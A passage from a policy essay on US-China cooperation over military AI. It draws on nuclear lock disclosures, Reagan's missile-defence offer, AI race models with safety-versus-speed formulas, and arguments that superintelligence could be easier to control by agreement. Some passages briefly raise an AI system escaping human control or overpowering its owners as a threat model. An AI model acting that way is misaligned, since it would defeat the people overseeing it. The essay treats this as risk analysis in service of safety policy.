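Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers AI in nuclear matters a more promising subject for agreements than other areas of AI or nuclear policy. The United States and China clearly share an interest here, but they fear different things. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers feared that American AI could help find and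 strike China's nuclear missiles. A promise to keep humans in charge of launching missiles would not address that fear. China would probably prefer limits on AI that searches for its missiles, but these would be very hard to verify because the same software can analyse satellite images for many other purposes.

### What the United States told its enemy about nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where an ally or a rogue officer might otherwise have been able to use one. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pentagon official John McNaughton described the locks in a public speech. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would fit similar locks, because an unauthorised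 Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

The United States could disclose this safely because the principle was simple. McNaughton could explain that a weapon needed a code from higher command without revealing how engineers had wired the lock. Soviet weapons later had coded locks too, although it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure influenced this.

Sharing the locks became harder as engineers built them deeper into the warheads. In the 1990s the Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for information about the locks because explaining them would have revealed too much about American warhead design. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable the warheads. A country given a design can at least build the device itself and check every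 part.

A rival also can't see whether anyone uses the locks. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

For a drone, the equivalent would be a separate chip that keeps the firing circuit disconnected until the operator's approval arrives. A state could publish the chip's design and the results of attempts to bypass it while keeping the recognition model secret. Its rivals could then make their own drones safer without learning how to hide a tank from that state's drones. Armed forces would have one good reason to resist the lock, which is that a jammed drone may have to give up its attack, whereas a nuclear missile in its silo can wait for a code. They would be most tempted to remove the lock in wars where jamming is common,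 and those are the wars for which states are buying these drones.

Other safety methods are less suitable for sharing because they also make the weapon more effective. Unlike the nuclear locks, which did not make the bombs more powerful, training that stops a model from mistaking buses for tanks also makes it better at finding tanks.

### Why Gorbachev did not believe Reagan

President Reagan announced a plan to develop defences against nuclear missiles in March 1983 and later offered to share them with the Soviet Union. He seems to have meant it, although many of his officials disliked the idea. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy equipment. Gorbachev wanted the Americans to keep their research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan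 refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

Gorbachev had several reasons to doubt the offer. The defences did not exist yet, and Reagan could not commit future presidents to sharing them. An imperfect shield would also be most useful to a country that struck first, because it would then have to stop only the few missiles its enemy had left. If the United States had finished its shield a few years before sharing it, the Soviet Union would have been in danger during those years.

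The two countries later cooperated on a much smaller scale. Over the New Year of 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado and watched early-warning data, in case the "millennium bug" in old computers caused a false alarm. That June the two presidents agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow to exchange such data, but it never opened.

Eric Drexler, who writes about the long-term effects of technology, hopes that AI will make joint defence more realistic. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler suggests that states could keep competing for now and later switch to producing mainly defensive weapons. They would prepare by working together on verification, safety standards and defensive uses of AI. But software that recognises incoming drones is weapons AI, and a country with a copy could use it to find drones that the software misses. A joint defence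 against terrorists' drones would be easier, as long as no country relied on the shared software to protect its main forces.

An American offer to share defensive AI with China would meet the same disbelief today. The United States restricts chip sales to China, so it could not easily persuade China that it would hand over the software that runs on those chips.

### One authority, or a cartel

A single authority for weapons AI would have to go further than the Baruch Plan of 1946, since its staff would learn how every member's weapons find their targets. Any member could use that knowledge in a secret project. Rivals willing to take this risk would probably no longer need the weapons against each other.

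In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose a less ambitious arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would have a reason to join, because governments might pay more for approved products and exclude other suppliers. The visible differences would help inspectors, but armed forces may not want them, since an enemy could also use them to choose targets.

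### Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

Rivals would also learn something about each other's capabilities from many of these exchanges. Countries often arm out of fear, so this could calm a race if what they learned was reassuring. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warned that armed forces might cut testing short because they expect others to deploy first. Better information could correct that belief or confirm it.

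Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study this with a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities matter for each team:

- its capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ;
- its safety level s, which it chooses between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety);
- its enmity e towards the other teams, between 0 and 1.

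The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its skill and s is its level of precaution, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions.

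If two teams both know that one is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the other team would gain by taking more risk and overtaking it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

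The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, openness almost triples the danger. A reckless team wins only if both teams are weak when capabilities are private, which is rare, whereas the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind when capabilities are public, which happens more often. In the third row, openness reduces the danger because the leader has less reason to cut corners when there is less enmity. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but armed forces learn something about their own systems' capabilities by testing them.

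Armstrong and colleagues therefore see a case for more sharing in some races and more secrecy in others, though they note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They are more confident that reducing enmity helps and that merging teams usually helps.

#### When the leader can lose

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one of two states leads by d, after subtracting what each gives up for safety, its chance of winning is

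1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is 6, a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time, and as m increases further the result approaches that of the earlier model.

If openness shows states that they are far apart, they compete less, because the one behind can't catch up by taking risks and the leader need not hurry. But if it shows them that they are close, they drastically cut safety in order to win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when it is below. They expect early research to be less decisive than the last stages of a race, so openness should help most at the start.

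Two episodes from 1957 illustrate the difference. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think knowing the truth might have prevented a dangerous build-up. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was public and showed that the two countries were closely matched. The United States then sped up its space programme. These cases fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. The United States built over 1,000 missiles by 1965, well after learning how few the Soviet Union had.

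Political scientists disagree about AI in a similar way. In the collection edited with Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because countries are most likely to miscalculate when they are unsure what their rivals have. Kreps and colleagues report Miles Brundage's reply that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. If the models are right, the danger is greatest when rivals are close and think the race is decisive. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", so proof that China was nearly level might make his administration less careful.

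These results apply to revealing capability. Sharing a safety method that barely slows development has a different effect. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving how much safety slows a team is equivalent to doubling μ, which lowers the danger regardless of what each team knows. In the first row of the table, it would reduce the risk under full openness from 67 to 42 percent. This supports publishing a design for an approval lock while keeping secret how well a drone finds its targets.

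Both models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally. That is plausible if an AI system starts a nuclear war or escapes human control, but not if a drone hits a bus, because the people who cut corners on safety may suffer very little.

### Is superintelligence easier to control than a drone?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states could agree to control superintelligence more easily than military AI in general. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They begin with the assumption behind most arguments for a race, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.

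If that is true, they reply, winning would be dangerous too. A rival would have good reason to attack the project's data centres before the system was finished, or to steal the results. An AI system that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. If the owner kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

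They conclude that rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if

10p ≥ 2p + 1(1 − p), so p ≥ 1/9

A state would need to be only about 11 percent sure that its rival would not race, so even weak verification could be enough. But this result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be 50 percent sure. If it were more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did, and verification could not prevent it. The disagreement is therefore about how bad it would be to win, and leaders who think they can control superintelligence will value racing alone much more highly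 than Katzke and Futerman do.

Katzke and Futerman accept Vaynman and Volpe's reasons for thinking that an agreement on AI in general is unlikely to work, but they expect superintelligence to be different. Satellites could detect the data centres that a superintelligence project would need. No army or economy depends on superintelligence yet, so inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets. The danger is also so great that states might accept more leakage than they would for an ordinary weapon.

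The point about dependence seems right, but the one about visibility is weaker, because an inspector at a data centre may not be able to tell a company's next product from a step towards superintelligence. Governments would also have to agree on what to prohibit, which Trump and Xi do not seem to have tried to do in Shenzhen.

An agreement of this kind would not cover most weapons AI. Katzke and Futerman would deal with military drones in separate agreements, and their reasons for optimism do not apply to those agreements. A drone's AI model is small, many armies already use similar ones, and a country that secretly improved its own would not expect humans to lose control of the world as a result.

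### Objections from both sides

People who want to prohibit autonomous weapons can object that joint safety work accepts the weapons it is supposed to make safer. The ICRC's worry about soldiers who are trying to surrender applies even to a drone that works as designed. Governments could also use the results of joint tests of a drone's controls to defend buying more drones. Nuclear locks give this objection some support, because they made it politically easier for the United States to keep its nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe.

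Supporters of cooperation can reply that Russia and the United States can block binding rules in the UN talks, and that armed forces are buying the weapons in the meantime. Warning a rival about an out-of-control drone does not imply approval of it. Inspectors would also need reliable tests and sealed records to enforce a ban. This reply works well for incident reports and testing methods but is less convincing for joint development, which would give both governments an investment to protect.

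Other sceptics expect the leading country never to share anything important. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted guardrails with China but also wanted to "maintain an advantage" (Mitchell, *Hegseth*, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Many sceptics also fear that the United States would keep an agreement and China would not. CNAS agrees that China has a poor record, citing a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but argues that talks also let Washington warn Beijing how it would respond to particular actions.

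The sceptics are probably right that rivals won't share recognition models, training data and test failures, since even allies seldom do. But a leader will sometimes share other information, as the United States did when it described the locks on its nuclear weapons to its main enemy during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. Drexler adds that a leader cannot be sure of staying ahead, because it does not know what its rivals have stolen or how its systems will perform in a war. That uncertainty is a good reason to want rules early, although governments that believe they are winning have often ignored it.

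The United States also made its 1962 disclosure without requiring a treaty or anything in return. A state that developed a reliable approval lock for drones could likewise publish the design, and that state would be safer if even one rival copied it.
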